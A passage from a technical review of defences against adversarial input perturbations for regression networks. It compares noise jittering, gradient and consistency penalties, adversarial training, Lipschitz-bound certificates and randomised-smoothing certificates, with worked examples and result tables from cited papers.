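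Noise that is stronger in some directions than others might close part of that gap. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that the best distribution of input changes for robust training is neither Gaussian nor equal in all directions. But finding that distribution requires knowing the network's weak directions, and jittering is attractive mainly because it doesn't require this knowledge.

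### Jittering deep networks

Krainovic and colleagues then trained U-nets, convolutional networks that compress an image and rebuild it, for denoising, deconvolution (undoing a blur) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). For the first two, they used about 34,000 crops of ImageNet photographs, each 128 by 128 pixels. For MRI, they used about 31,000 slices from knee scans and trained the network to rebuild each slice from a quarter of the usual measurements. They attacked the networks using PGD, with each perturbation limited to an L2 radius. The perturbation's squared length was up to 30% of the measurement's for photographs and up to 3% for MRI.

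On denoising, jittering was as robust as adversarial training. It also had a lower clean error, and this advantage grew with the attack radius. A search over noise levels found optimal values close to those the theorem predicts, which is impressive because photographs don't lie in a linear subspace and a U-net isn't a linear function. (The prediction assumed a subspace of 32,000 dimensions out of 49,152.)

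On deconvolution and MRI, jittering made the networks considerably more robust than ordinary training did, but adversarial training made them more robust still, as the linear theory suggests it should. A defence matters more on these two problems than on denoising, because ordinary networks were much more fragile on them. At high noise levels, jittering also produced smoother images than adversarial training, most noticeably on deconvolution. In a medical scan, smoothing could remove the detail a doctor is looking for.

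Jittering adds almost no training time. Training a denoiser took 3.0 GPU hours with or without it, compared with 9.7 hours for adversarial training with three attack steps per image. However, these figures exclude the search for the right noise level, which requires training and attacking a network at each candidate level. Krainovic and colleagues tuned the noise separately for each attack radius, so their results show how well jittering works when the defender knows how strong the attack will be.

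They also tested an output-gradient penalty on greyscale photographs, estimating the squared size of the Jacobian by random projection. In the linear model, this penalty and weight decay are both equivalent to jittering. With U-nets, the gradient penalty was about as robust as jittering and adversarial training, with a slightly higher clean error than jittering. It avoided the excessive smoothing but took four times as long per epoch and used 1.4 times as much memory. Weight decay did worse on both clean and attacked images. The equivalence between jittering and the gradient penalty therefore largely holds in deep networks, but weight decay is no longer equivalent.

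Earlier evidence on jittering was mixed. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, found that without jittering, a network's reconstruction error rose sharply once the adversarial noise reached about 15%. They concluded that networks trained on noiseless data tend to learn accurate but unstable rules. But Krainovic and colleagues cite work by Gandikota and others in which a deblurring network was sensitive to attacks despite jittering. The attacks were limited in L-infinity norm, and the noise level was fixed. The mismatch of norms could explain the failure, but so could a badly chosen noise level or the difficulty of deblurring.

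### Where the noise goes

Guan and Davenport (2024), in *SGD Jittering*, tested a different way of adding noise. Their networks reconstruct a signal in ten rounds, each of which compares the current estimate with the measurement and applies a learned correction. Input jittering adds noise once, to the measurement, while their method adds fresh noise in every round during training. For denoising, they prove that this reduces the error under random Gaussian changes compared with ordinary training. The proof doesn't cover attacks, so the evidence on attacks is experimental.

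The experiments covered two problems, MRI of the knee and seismic deconvolution, which recovers layers of rock from the echoes of an artificial wave. Each problem was tested with two types of network, which differ in how they apply the learned correction. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels on clean measurements, then under a PGD attack with an L2 radius of 1. Higher is better, and a drop of 3 decibels means the mean squared error has roughly doubled.

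| Training | Seismic, gradient type | Seismic, proximal type | MRI, gradient type | MRI, proximal type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.6 → 28.9 | 34.9 → 28.8 | 28.2 → 25.7 | 27.9 → 22.8 |
| Input jittering | 32.9 → 30.1 | 33.0 → 30.6 | 28.2 → 25.1 | 24.9 → 24.4 |
| Noise in every round | 35.1 → 29.9 | 35.1 → 29.9 | 28.2 → 26.8 | 28.2 → 27.6 |
| Adversarial training | 33.5 → 30.3 | 33.0 → 31.4 | 27.7 → 27.2 | 27.2 → 26.8 |

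On the seismic data, input jittering helped against the attack but made the error on clean data much worse. For the gradient type, it cut the attacked mean squared error by 25% and raised the clean error by 49%. Its results on MRI were erratic. One type of network scored about the same on clean scans and worse under attack, while the other gained 1.6 decibels under attack and lost 3 on clean scans. Guan and Davenport list one noise level per problem, chosen for both accuracy and robustness, so input jittering could probably do better if it were tuned separately for each network.

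Noise in every round avoided the loss of clean accuracy in all four cases. Adversarial training was more robust in three of them, but noise in every round was 0.8 decibels ahead on the proximal MRI network. On MRI, training with noise was also about 20 times faster than adversarial training, which ran 20 attack steps per example. The noise-based method came notably close in robustness, given that the adversarially trained networks had been trained on the same kind of attack, at the same radius, as the test.

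Random training works even better when the attacker has few choices. Roy, Chakraborty and Alam (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, trained neural operators to predict how a wave described by 64 numbers evolves under Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow. Their attacker adds a smooth bump to the starting wave and searches for the bump's most damaging position and height. They trained all the networks on 600 simulations. The table shows relative errors, and the difference is a rough measure of the damage.

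| Training data | Clean error | Attacked error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth waves only | 3.27% | 12.15% | 8.88 points |
| 60% with random bumps | 3.97% | 4.53% | 0.56 points |
| Bumps placed where attacks succeeded | 1.69% | 1.74% | 0.05 points |

The simulator recalculated the correct target for every altered input, so this isn't strictly jittering. The usual objection that a regression network should respond to a real change therefore doesn't apply.

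Training on random bumps removed about 94% of the damage. The attacker controls only two numbers, so 360 random examples cover the possibilities well, whereas no practical number could cover an L-infinity ball in 384 dimensions. Training on the worst bumps found by a search cut the attacked error by a further 2.8 points, but most of that came from better clean accuracy, possibly because this network trained for longer. It had 200 epochs at the start and another 100 after each of about 28 rounds of new data, while the other networks apparently had only the first 200.

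## How do stability penalties compare with training on attacked inputs?

Adversarial training attacks each training input and trains the network to still predict the original true value. For a linear model, this is exactly the same as adding two stability penalties to the squared error. For a neural network, the two methods are close only when the attack radius is small. Neither method consistently does better in the few direct comparisons on regression networks.

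### The exact attacked loss of a linear model

Take a linear model with weights w and residual r = f(x) − y. An input change Δ moves the prediction by d = w·Δ, so the squared error becomes (r + d)². Within an attack radius ε, d can take any value from −ε‖w‖\* to ε‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights. As Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, show, the attacker does best at the end of this range that has the same sign as the residual:

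max (f(x + Δ) − y)² = (|r| + ε‖w‖\*)² = r² + 2ε|r|‖w‖\* + ε²‖w‖\*²

In the running example, the three terms are 0.25, 0.60 and 0.36, which add up to the attacked error of 1.21.

A linear model's output gradient is its weight vector w, and its loss gradient is 2rw. The cross term 2ε|r|‖w‖\* is therefore a loss-gradient penalty with coefficient ε, in the unsquared form that Nguyen and Raff used as a baseline. The term ε²‖w‖\*² is a squared output-gradient penalty with coefficient ε². Adversarial training applies both penalties, and the radius ε determines both coefficients.

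The output-gradient penalty comes fairly close to training on attacked inputs, even without the cross term. Ribeiro and Schön show that the average attacked squared error is always between one and two times the sum of the average clean squared error and ε²‖w‖\*². In the running example the ratio is 1.21 / 0.61, or 1.98, which is close to two because |r| and ε‖w‖\* are almost equal. The loss-gradient penalty has no such guarantee, because it vanishes when the residual is zero.

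The penalty also depends on the loss. For a convex loss that grows with the absolute residual, Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the attack replaces |r| with |r| + ε‖w‖\*. If the loss is the absolute error, adversarial training is therefore exactly equivalent to adding an output-gradient penalty with weight ε, with no cross term.

### Lasso and ridge regression

For linear models, adversarial training resembles lasso when the attacks have an L-infinity limit and ridge regression when they have an L2 limit. Lasso adds λ times the L1 norm of the weights to the mean squared error, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Ridge regression adds λ times the squared L2 norm, which shrinks the weights but rarely sets any to zero.

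The cross term prevents an exact match because it depends on the residuals as well as the weights. Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) give conditions that remove the dependence on the residuals. The features must average zero, the targets must be positive, and the weights must be small enough that no prediction can exceed its target. The average absolute residual then equals the average target, which is constant. The penalty therefore depends only on ‖w‖\*, so lasso or ridge regression gives the same solution for some λ, though there is no formula for converting ε into λ.

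A model with an intercept normally doesn't meet these conditions, because it predicts too high for some examples and too low for others. However, Ribeiro and colleagues find that a similar equivalence holds approximately when the features are distributed symmetrically around zero, whatever the signs of the targets and residuals.

*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) shows the similarity in data on 442 diabetes patients, with ten measurements each and a score for disease progression a year later. The paper plots each weight as the radius or λ increases. The plots for L-infinity adversarial training and lasso are very similar, and both methods set some weights to zero. L2 adversarial training resembles ridge regression until the radius reaches about 0.3, when all ten weights drop to zero, whereas ridge regression shrinks them gradually.

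### Two thresholds

The sudden drop is a general property of adversarial training. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that all the weights are zero once the radius reaches

‖Σ xᵢyᵢ‖ / Σ|yᵢ|

where the sums run over the training examples and the norm is the one that limits the attack. For normally distributed data in standard units and an L-infinity attack, this works out at about 1.25 times the largest correlation between any one feature and the target. A radius of 0.1 would therefore make a linear model useless only if every correlation were below about 0.08.

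When there are more features than training examples, adversarial training has a second threshold. Many sets of weights then fit the training data exactly, and the one with the smallest dual norm is called the minimum-norm interpolator. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that this interpolator is the solution to adversarial training at every radius up to the threshold, which can be computed from the data. Ridge regression reaches the same solution only in the limit as λ goes to zero.

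With a single training example, the two thresholds coincide. Let x have length 1 and let y be 1. The table gives the trained model's prediction at x, for L2 adversarial training and for ridge regression with λ = ε²:

| Radius ε | Adversarial training | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.20 |

The cross term causes the exact fit. When the prediction moves slightly away from y, the cross term rises in proportion to the residual. For a small radius, this increase outweighs the reduction in loss from smaller weights. A loss-gradient penalty can therefore push a flexible model towards fitting its training data exactly, including the noise. Adversarial training still yields the exact fit that is least sensitive to the attack.

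### How strong should a penalty be?

The linear formula suggests a starting penalty weight of ε² for a squared output-gradient penalty and ε for an unsquared loss-gradient penalty. But a fixed output-gradient penalty can't reproduce adversarial training on every data set, because the cross term in the adversarial loss grows with the residuals. Adversarial training therefore shrinks the model's weights more when the data are noisy.

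Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, makes this connection precise for linear models trained by stochastic gradient descent on normally distributed inputs. If L2 adversarial training converges, it converges to the solution of a ridge regression, and the λ of that regression depends on the ratio of the weights' length b to the root mean squared residual s. For a small learning rate, setting the derivative of the average attacked loss to zero gives

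λ = ε(ε + 0.80 s/b) / (1 + 0.80 εb/s)

With ε = 0.1 and b = 1, the λ that matches adversarial training is 0.005 when s is 0.05, 0.043 when s is 0.5, and 0.163 when s is 2. A fixed λ = ε² = 0.01 would penalise more heavily than adversarial training in the first case and less heavily in the other two.

This automatic adjustment is useful even without an attack. To guarantee a given accuracy on clean data, lasso needs a λ proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, which is usually unknown. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for L-infinity adversarial training with a radius that doesn't depend on the noise. On a wheat genetics data set, a radius chosen this way gave about the same accuracy as lasso with a λ chosen by cross-validation.

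A radius chosen for clean accuracy may not suit defence, because it shrinks roughly as 1/√n for n training examples, whereas an attacker's radius doesn't depend on the size of the training set. In inverse problems, the radius can instead follow the measurement noise. *Explainable Learning Based Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2025) sets the radius equal to the noise level and proves that adversarial training of a class of linear reconstruction methods then gives a convergent scheme as the noise vanishes. Even against a known attack, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the best training radius wasn't always the attack radius, so several values are worth testing.

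Increasing a penalty's strength does not make up for penalising the wrong norm. Ribeiro and Schön give an example with m features, each a weak and noisy copy of the target, and a model that gives every feature a weight of 1/√m. The clean squared error is 1/m, which falls as features are added. The L2 norm of the weights stays at 1, but their L1 norm grows as √m. With 100 features and an attack radius of 0.1, the squared error is about 0.04 under an L2 attack and 1.17 under an L-infinity attack. Ridge regression penalises the L2 norm, so its penalty on this model stays the same as features are added, even though each one makes the model more vulnerable to L-infinity attacks.

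### Extending the formula to kernels

Kernel methods fit curved functions by applying a linear model to transformed features, possibly infinitely many. In *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025) let the attacker change these features instead of the input. The worst squared error is (|r| + ε‖f‖)², where r is the prediction error without an attack, ε is the maximum size of the attack, and ‖f‖ is the function norm that kernel ridge regression already penalises. They minimise this loss by repeatedly solving a weighted kernel ridge regression, usually for a few rounds.

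The formula also gives an upper bound on the damage from changing the input itself. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²), an input change of L2 length t moves the transformed features by √(2 − 2exp(−t²)). A feature radius of 0.1 therefore covers every input change of length up to about 0.07.

Their experiments include a direct comparison with adversarial training on inputs, using Abalone, a data set for predicting the age of shellfish. The table shows R², the share of the variance that a model explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean.

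| Training method | No attack | L2 attack, radius 0.1 | L-infinity attack, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature attack, radius 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature attack, radius 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input attack, L2 | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Input attack, L-infinity | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

The feature-space method clearly performed best, even though the test attacks changed the inputs. But training on attacked inputs hardly changed the model, which suggests that the training was poorly optimised or too weak. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect poor optimisation. The training radius is also unclear, because the paper gives it as both 0.1 and 0.05. Ridge regression was also at a disadvantage, because cross-validation had chosen its λ for clean accuracy. With a larger λ, it might have performed much closer to the feature-space method.

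### Where the match breaks down in networks

For a neural network, the output gradient at x takes the place of a linear model's weights, and the attacked loss is only approximately (|r| + ε‖∇f(x)‖\*)². A gradient penalty uses the slope at the training point to estimate how much the error grows at the edge of the allowed region, whereas adversarial training evaluates the network near that edge.

A gradient-based estimate of an attack's effect can be far too low if the function bends within the attack radius. For example, let f(x) = x + max(0, 20(x − 0.05)), and let the attack move x by up to 0.1 from 0. The gradient at 0 is 1, so the estimated shift in the output is 0.1, but the real shift is 1.1. If the residual is 0.5, the estimated squared error under attack is 0.36, while the real one is 2.56. PGD moves past the bend and finds the larger error. A finite-difference penalty misses the bend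 with a step of 0.01 but detects it with a step of 0.1, which takes no more computation.

A heavier penalty can compensate for mild curvature in the loss. Finlay and Oberman extend their analysis of an attacker with no fixed radius to curved losses. In this analysis, a larger δ penalises the attacker less for large changes. If the second derivative of the loss is at most C in any direction, they show that a squared loss-gradient penalty with weight δ/(2(1 − δC)) gives an upper bound on the adversarial training loss. The required weight grows without limit as δ approaches 1/C, and beyond that point the bound no longer applies.

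Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, measured how large input changes can get before a local penalty stops matching adversarial training. Their network classified handwritten digits and used ReLU units, so it behaves as an exactly linear function plus a constant as long as the same units stay active. Their penalty limits how far the output can move in sensitive directions, which they calculate from the active units. It matched 40-step adversarial training for changes of up to 1.2% of the image's L2 length, and three-step training up to 2%. Beyond those sizes, adversarial training was more robust. The crossover would probably occur at a different size in a regression network.

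Few studies directly compare stability penalties with training on attacked inputs for regression networks. Meleshin and colleagues found no consistent winner in their image-quality tests, and Krainovic and colleagues found the two methods about equally robust for denoising.

### Penalising the worst change in the prediction

A worst-case consistency penalty searches for the most damaging input change, as adversarial training does, but compares the altered prediction with the network's own clean prediction. The loss for one example is

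(f(x) − y)² + λ max (f(x + Δ) − f(x))²

where the maximum is over all changes within the attack radius. For a linear model, the penalty is λε²‖w‖\*², the same as a squared output-gradient penalty. For a curved function, it also counts damage that the gradient at x doesn't reveal. In the one-bend example, the maximum is 1.1² = 1.21, compared with a gradient-based estimate of 0.01.

This penalty limits the attacked error of any network. If r is the error on the clean input and D is the largest output deviation within the radius, the attacked squared error is at most (|r| + D)², which is never more than 2(r² + D²). In practice, training has to estimate D with an attack such as PGD, which may miss the worst point, so a small measured penalty does not guarantee that the network is stable.

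*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) uses an unsquared version of this penalty to train classifiers that face new kinds of attack over time. It compares the penalty with variation regularisation, which penalises the largest distance between the outputs at any two altered inputs. In the running example, the largest deviation from the clean prediction is 0.6, and the largest distance between the predictions at any two altered inputs is 1.2.

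A consistency penalty has two practical advantages over adversarial training. It doesn't need true values, so it can use unlabelled inputs and doesn't train the network to repeat a noisy target at every nearby point. It also has a separate weight λ, so a defender can trade accuracy for stability without changing the perturbation radius. As with any attack that maximises the change in output, the penalty's search for the worst nearby input must start from a slightly altered input.

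In regression, both methods penalise a network for following real changes in the true value. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (Sun, 2025) avoids this problem for networks that imitate a physics simulator. It uses the simulator to recalculate the correct output at each altered input, and its attack searches for inputs where the network's output differs from the simulator's. If the network f and the true function g are both linear, the worst squared error is (|r| + ε‖∇f − ∇g‖\*)². The ideal penalty would therefore act on the difference between the two gradients, so it would not penalise a correct slope.

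Sun reports that training on attacked inputs improved both clean accuracy and robustness on three standard physics problems. It worked better when the attack also used the physics simulator's derivatives. House prices and crime counts have no simulator to compute the true value for an attacked input, so a defender has to assume that the value stays fixed or estimate how much it should change, as ANSR does.

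### How much computation does each method need?

The table shows the computation for one training example in one training step. The last column gives the number of predictions that backpropagation must go through to update the weights.

| Method | Predictions | Input gradients | Predictions in the weight update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Finite-difference gradient penalty | 2 | 1 | 2 |
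| Training on FGSM inputs | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Training on ten-step PGD inputs | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Worst-case consistency penalty, ten steps | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| ANSR, 100 samples | 101 | 0 | up to 101 |

By this count, ANSR needs by far the most computation. But its samples are independent, so a computer can process them in parallel, whereas each PGD step depends on the one before. On networks as small as Nguyen and Raff's, ANSR may therefore take less time than the count suggests.

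The finite-difference penalty needs slightly more computation than one-step adversarial training on FGSM inputs, so the two are natural alternatives. In classifiers, one-step training can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its resistance to stronger attacks. Johnson and Rim cite earlier work that prevented this by penalising gradients that point in different directions at nearby inputs, which suggests that a penalty and a one-step attack can work well together.

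Penalties save time mainly when compared with adversarial training that uses many attack steps. Johnson and Rim's penalty took as long per epoch as 2.8 PGD steps, making it 8.7 times faster than 40-step adversarial training but only slightly faster than three-step training. In Meleshin and colleagues' tests, the gradient penalty was slower than adversarial training. Tuning can also cancel out any saving, because choosing a penalty's λ usually takes several training runs, each followed by an attack to measure the result, whereas adversarial training can start from the expected attack radius.

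## Can a limit on the output change be guaranteed?

A stability penalty measures sensitivity at or near the training inputs, so a small penalty does not guarantee a limit on the output change at a new input. For example, a network could learn f(x) = sin²(10πx) from training inputs at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, where the true value is always 0. The squared error and the output gradient are both zero at every training input, so a gradient penalty would not correct the function. But at x = 0.025 the slope is 31.4, and raising the input to 0.05 moves the prediction from 0.5 to 1.

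*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states that, for a differentiable function with one output and a convex domain, the L2 Lipschitz constant equals the largest gradient norm anywhere in the domain. The largest gradient norm at the training points is therefore only a lower bound on the constant.

A certificate is a proved bound on how far the output can move for any input change within a given radius. An upper bound K on the network's L2 Lipschitz constant provides a certificate, because no attack of L2 radius ε can move the prediction by more than Kε.

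The same constant K also covers L-infinity attacks, but less tightly, because the bound becomes Kε√D for D features. In the running example, where K is √14, a radius ε of 0.1 gives a bound of 0.65, close to the true worst case of 0.6. For the 384 features of CT Slices, √D is 19.6, and the bound can be far above the true worst case.

### Stable predictions can still be wrong

A network that always predicts 10 has a perfect certificate because its output never changes, but it is useless in practice. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the same point about classifiers and add that an input that has already been attacked can still receive a certificate. They conclude that certificates may give users a false sense of security.

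For regression, a certificate on an attacked input is still useful if the attacker stayed within the certified radius. The original input is then within that radius of the altered one, so the network's predictions for the two inputs differ by no more than the certified distance. This reasoning fails if the attacker went further, or rotated an image instead of changing its pixels slightly. Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping certificates private, because an attacker can use them to rule out places to search.

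### Bounding the Lipschitz constant

Ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) note in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer of ReLUs. Researchers therefore compute upper bounds. A bound that is too high still gives a valid but weaker certificate.

The simplest bound multiplies the spectral norms of the weight matrices. (A matrix's spectral norm is the most it can stretch any vector.) It works because ReLU and tanh units never amplify a change, but it is often loose because it assumes that every layer's worst case happens at once. A two-unit network from Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, shows the problem:

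f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5

This function stays within 0.085 of cos x between −π/2 and π/2. Both weight matrices have a spectral norm of √2, so the product bound on the slope is 2, but the steepest slope is only about 0.93. The bound is loose because the slopes of the two tanh units partly cancel. Each is between 0 and 1, and the network's slope is their difference, so its size can't exceed 1.

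*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced LipSDP, a method that finds such cancellations automatically. For one hidden layer with output weights αⱼ, it works as follows:

1. Let the input change by Δ, which changes the value entering unit j by aⱼ and the value leaving it by bⱼ. Because the unit's slope is between 0 and 1, bⱼ lies between 0 and aⱼ, and so bⱼ(aⱼ − bⱼ) is never negative.
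2. Look for a number ρ and non-negative multipliers λⱼ such that, for every possible Δ and every bⱼ,

   ρ‖Δ‖² − (Σ αⱼbⱼ)² ≥ 2 Σ λⱼbⱼ(aⱼ − bⱼ)

3. The right-hand side can't be negative, so neither can the left. The prediction, which changes by Σ αⱼbⱼ, therefore moves by at most √ρ times the length of Δ.
4. Find the smallest ρ for which this works.

The inequality holds for all changes exactly when a certain symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Its entries are linear in ρ and the multipliers, so the search is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard software can solve. For the two-unit network, setting ρ and both multipliers to 1 makes the difference between the two sides equal to (Δ − b₁ − b₂)², which is never negative. The bound is therefore 1, which is half the product bound and 7% above the true constant.

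A certificate guarantees a limit only if its proof is correct. The 2019 paper offered three variants of LipSDP, and Pauli and colleagues used this same two-unit network to show that the most accurate variant does not guarantee a valid bound. Its conditions allowed a bound arbitrarily close to zero for a function almost as steep as a cosine. Pauli and colleagues based their training method on the other two variants.

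All these bounds are global, the kind Nguyen and Raff rejected. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) computes bounds that apply only within a small ball around one input. Within 0.1 of x = 0, for example, each tanh in the two-unit network has a slope between 0.36 and 0.49, so the network's slope is at most 0.13. An attack of radius 0.1 can then move the prediction by at most 0.013, compared with 0.1 under the global bound. In the paper's experiments, the local bound approached the exact norm of the Jacobian at the ball's centre as the ball shrank.

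### Training with the bound in the loss

Pauli and colleagues added the squared Lipschitz bound to the training loss, multiplied by a coefficient that sets the balance between accuracy and stability. The matrix condition contains products of the multipliers and the network's weights, so it isn't convex in both together. They therefore fixed the multipliers at values computed from a network trained in the usual way. They trained the network with ADMM (alternating direction method of multipliers), which keeps two copies of the weights. Gradient descent reduces the prediction error of one copy, a semidefinite program reduces the Lipschitz bound of the other, and a third update pushes the two copies together.

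A second version enforces a chosen limit on the Lipschitz constant instead of penalising the bound. The guarantee applies to the copy of the weights that the semidefinite program updates, so that is the copy to deploy. A lower limit generally worsens the fit, and a network that fits noisy targets can't have an arbitrarily small Lipschitz constant.

ADMM may not converge on this problem. In *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, Yin and Lesage-Landry start from a trained network and improve it by solving a convex problem. They fix the output weights and require each ReLU to stay on or off at each training point, as it was in the starting network. The predictions at the training points are then linear in the remaining weights, so the squared error is convex. The Lipschitz condition is also convex when the multipliers are fixed.

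This is a convex restriction of the original problem, because it covers only some of the possible networks. These include the starting network, so the solution can't have a higher training loss (squared error plus Lipschitz penalty) than the starting network. Recomputing the multipliers and solving again can only lower the loss further. But a network with a different on-off pattern may be better, and a lower training loss doesn't guarantee a lower error on new or attacked inputs.

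Yin and Lesage-Landry tested networks with 100 hidden units on regression data from the UCI repository and on the synthetic Rastrigin function. They trained each starting network by ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), by adversarial training on PGD inputs, or by ADMM, and repeated every experiment ten times. They compared the starting network with two improved versions, one from their convex method and one from further ADMM training. They tested each network with PGD at radii of 0 (clean inputs), 0.1 and 0.2. The table shows where the convex method alone had the lowest median error across the three radii.

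| Data set | Started from SGD | Started from adversarial training | Started from ADMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Solar | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wine | Yes | No | Yes |
| Servo | Yes | No | No |

The convex method was clearly better in eight of the twelve combinations, but the paper lists no clear win on Rastrigin. On servo and wine, the method had no consistent lead when the starting network had already been adversarially trained.

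A second experiment measured the training loss. Starting from ADMM networks, the convex method lowered the loss by 3.7% to 7.5% on average, depending on the data set. On the servo data set the loss fell by 5.9%, but the method had no consistent lead there in the attack test when it started from ADMM networks. When Yin and Lesage-Landry kept only a random 50 of the 100 on-off patterns, the loss rose on every data set and more than doubled on wine and Rastrigin.

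The paper reports errors under PGD and training losses, but not the Lipschitz bounds of the finished networks. Its results therefore show that penalising the bound can help against one attack, but not how strong the resulting certificates are. A defender can also compute a certificate for a network trained another way. In the LipSDP experiments, digit classifiers trained on PGD inputs had smaller Lipschitz bounds than ordinary ones, even though their training did not involve the Lipschitz constant.

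### The limit of scale

The semidefinite program is practical for 100 hidden units but not for a large network. According to ul Abdeen and colleagues, its computation grows with the cube of the number of activation units, so a network with 1,000 units needs about a thousand times the computation of one with 100. Training requires still more computation because the program must run at every iteration. Yin and Lesage-Landry leave deep networks to future work.

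Splitting the problem into smaller pieces makes deep networks easier to handle. The LipSDP experiments divided a network with 100 hidden layers into sub-networks of six layers each. Xu and Sivaranjani pass information from one layer to the next, so the computation grows only linearly with depth, but their method only measures networks that have already been trained.

For training, ul Abdeen and colleagues replace the single large condition with one per layer, and impose each only on random low-dimensional projections. They tested this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which are all classification tasks. Splitting the condition also loses much of the original advantage, because the best value for each separate layer is its squared spectral norm, and combining the layers gives the product bound again. For the two-unit network, the bound is then 2 instead of 1.

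### Predicting an average over noise

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of scale because it never looks inside the network. It replaces the prediction f(x) with the average prediction under Gaussian noise,

g(x) = E[f(x + e)]

where every feature of e has standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight L2 guarantee for classifiers of this kind and certified an ImageNet classifier as correct on 49% of images for changes of L2 length below 0.5. The guarantee covers the average g, not the original network f, so the defender has to deploy g.

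*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) derives a certificate from the variance of the noisy predictions. An attack that moves the input by δ also moves every noisy input by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the distributions of noisy inputs before and after the attack mostly overlap, so the average prediction can't change much unless f varies a lot.

A short proof makes this exact. Let w be the density of the moved cloud divided by that of the original. Then

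g(x + δ) − g(x) = E[(f(x + e) − g(x))(w − 1)]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this average is at most the product of the root-mean-square sizes of its two factors. The first is √C, where C is the variance of f(x + e). The second depends only on the distance moved and the noise level, and a standard Gaussian integral gives it:

|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ √C × √(exp(‖δ‖²/σ²) − 1)

Suppose the user can tolerate a change of τ in the prediction. (Zhang and Frank write ε for this tolerance, which here stands for the attack radius.) Setting the right-hand side equal to τ and solving for the distance gives the certified L2 radius:

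R = σ √(log(1 + τ²/C))

With σ = 0.25 and a tolerance of 0.2, the radius is about 0.32 for a variance of 0.01 and about 0.42 for a variance of 0.0025. Zhang and Frank also show that some function reaches this limit, so knowing the variance alone isn't enough to guarantee a larger radius.

### What the gradient adds

The variance doesn't distinguish a steady slope from erratic bumps. A straight slope can't change the average by more than its gradient times the distance moved, whereas bumps could be hiding a much larger change. Zhang and Frank therefore also use G, the L2 norm of the gradient of g. A slope of size G accounts for σ²G² of the variance, and the worst change within radius R becomes

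R·G + √(C − σ²G²) × √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²)

The certified radius is the largest R that keeps this within the tolerance. For the same example, with a variance of 0.01, the results are:

| Gradient norm G | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| Unknown | 0.317 |
| 0 | 0.348 |
| 0.2 | 0.319 |
| 0.4 | 0.500 |

Knowing the gradient never reduces the radius, but a smaller gradient doesn't always mean a larger radius. At G = 0.4, the slope accounts for all of the variance, so the function must be linear and the formula gives the exact radius, 0.2/0.4. At G = 0, the same variance must come entirely from nonlinear variation, so the worst-case output change can be larger.

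Nobody knows C or G exactly in practice, so Zhang and Frank estimate both from thousands of noisy predictions and use the least favourable values within a confidence interval. These intervals rely on an approximation that approaches exactness as the sample grows, so the stated confidence isn't strictly guaranteed for a finite sample. Their strongest version also uses the mean prediction and the known output range, such as −180 to 180 degrees for an angle.

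### Certificates for digits and faces

Zhang and Frank tested their certificates on a network that estimates the rotation angle of a handwritten digit. The network's average error on clean images was 4.5 degrees, and the tolerance was 10 degrees. They compared their method with α-smoothing, an earlier method by Rekavandi and colleagues that discards the most extreme noisy predictions and averages the rest. The α-smoothing certificate uses only the probability that a noisy prediction falls within the tolerated range.

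The table shows the average certified L2 radius over 100 test images, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Both versions by Zhang and Frank use the mean and the output range.

| Noise level σ | Variance only | Variance and gradient | α-smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.090 | 0.078 | 0.120 |
| 0.12 | 0.058 | 0.068 | 0.049 |
| 0.25 | 0.045 | 0.081 | 0.002 |
| 0.50 | 0.059 | 0.156 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.064 | 0.207 | 0 |

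α-smoothing did best at the lowest noise level, but it certified nothing once σ reached 0.5. The gradient version did better overall because it could use much more noise. In the main comparison, which used each method's best noise level and 90% confidence, the gradient version's average radius was 0.210, about 1.8 times that of α-smoothing. It certified all 100 images, and α-smoothing certified 94. At a radius of 0.15, the gradient version gave a certified prediction within 10 degrees of the truth on 95% of images, compared with 39% for α-smoothing.

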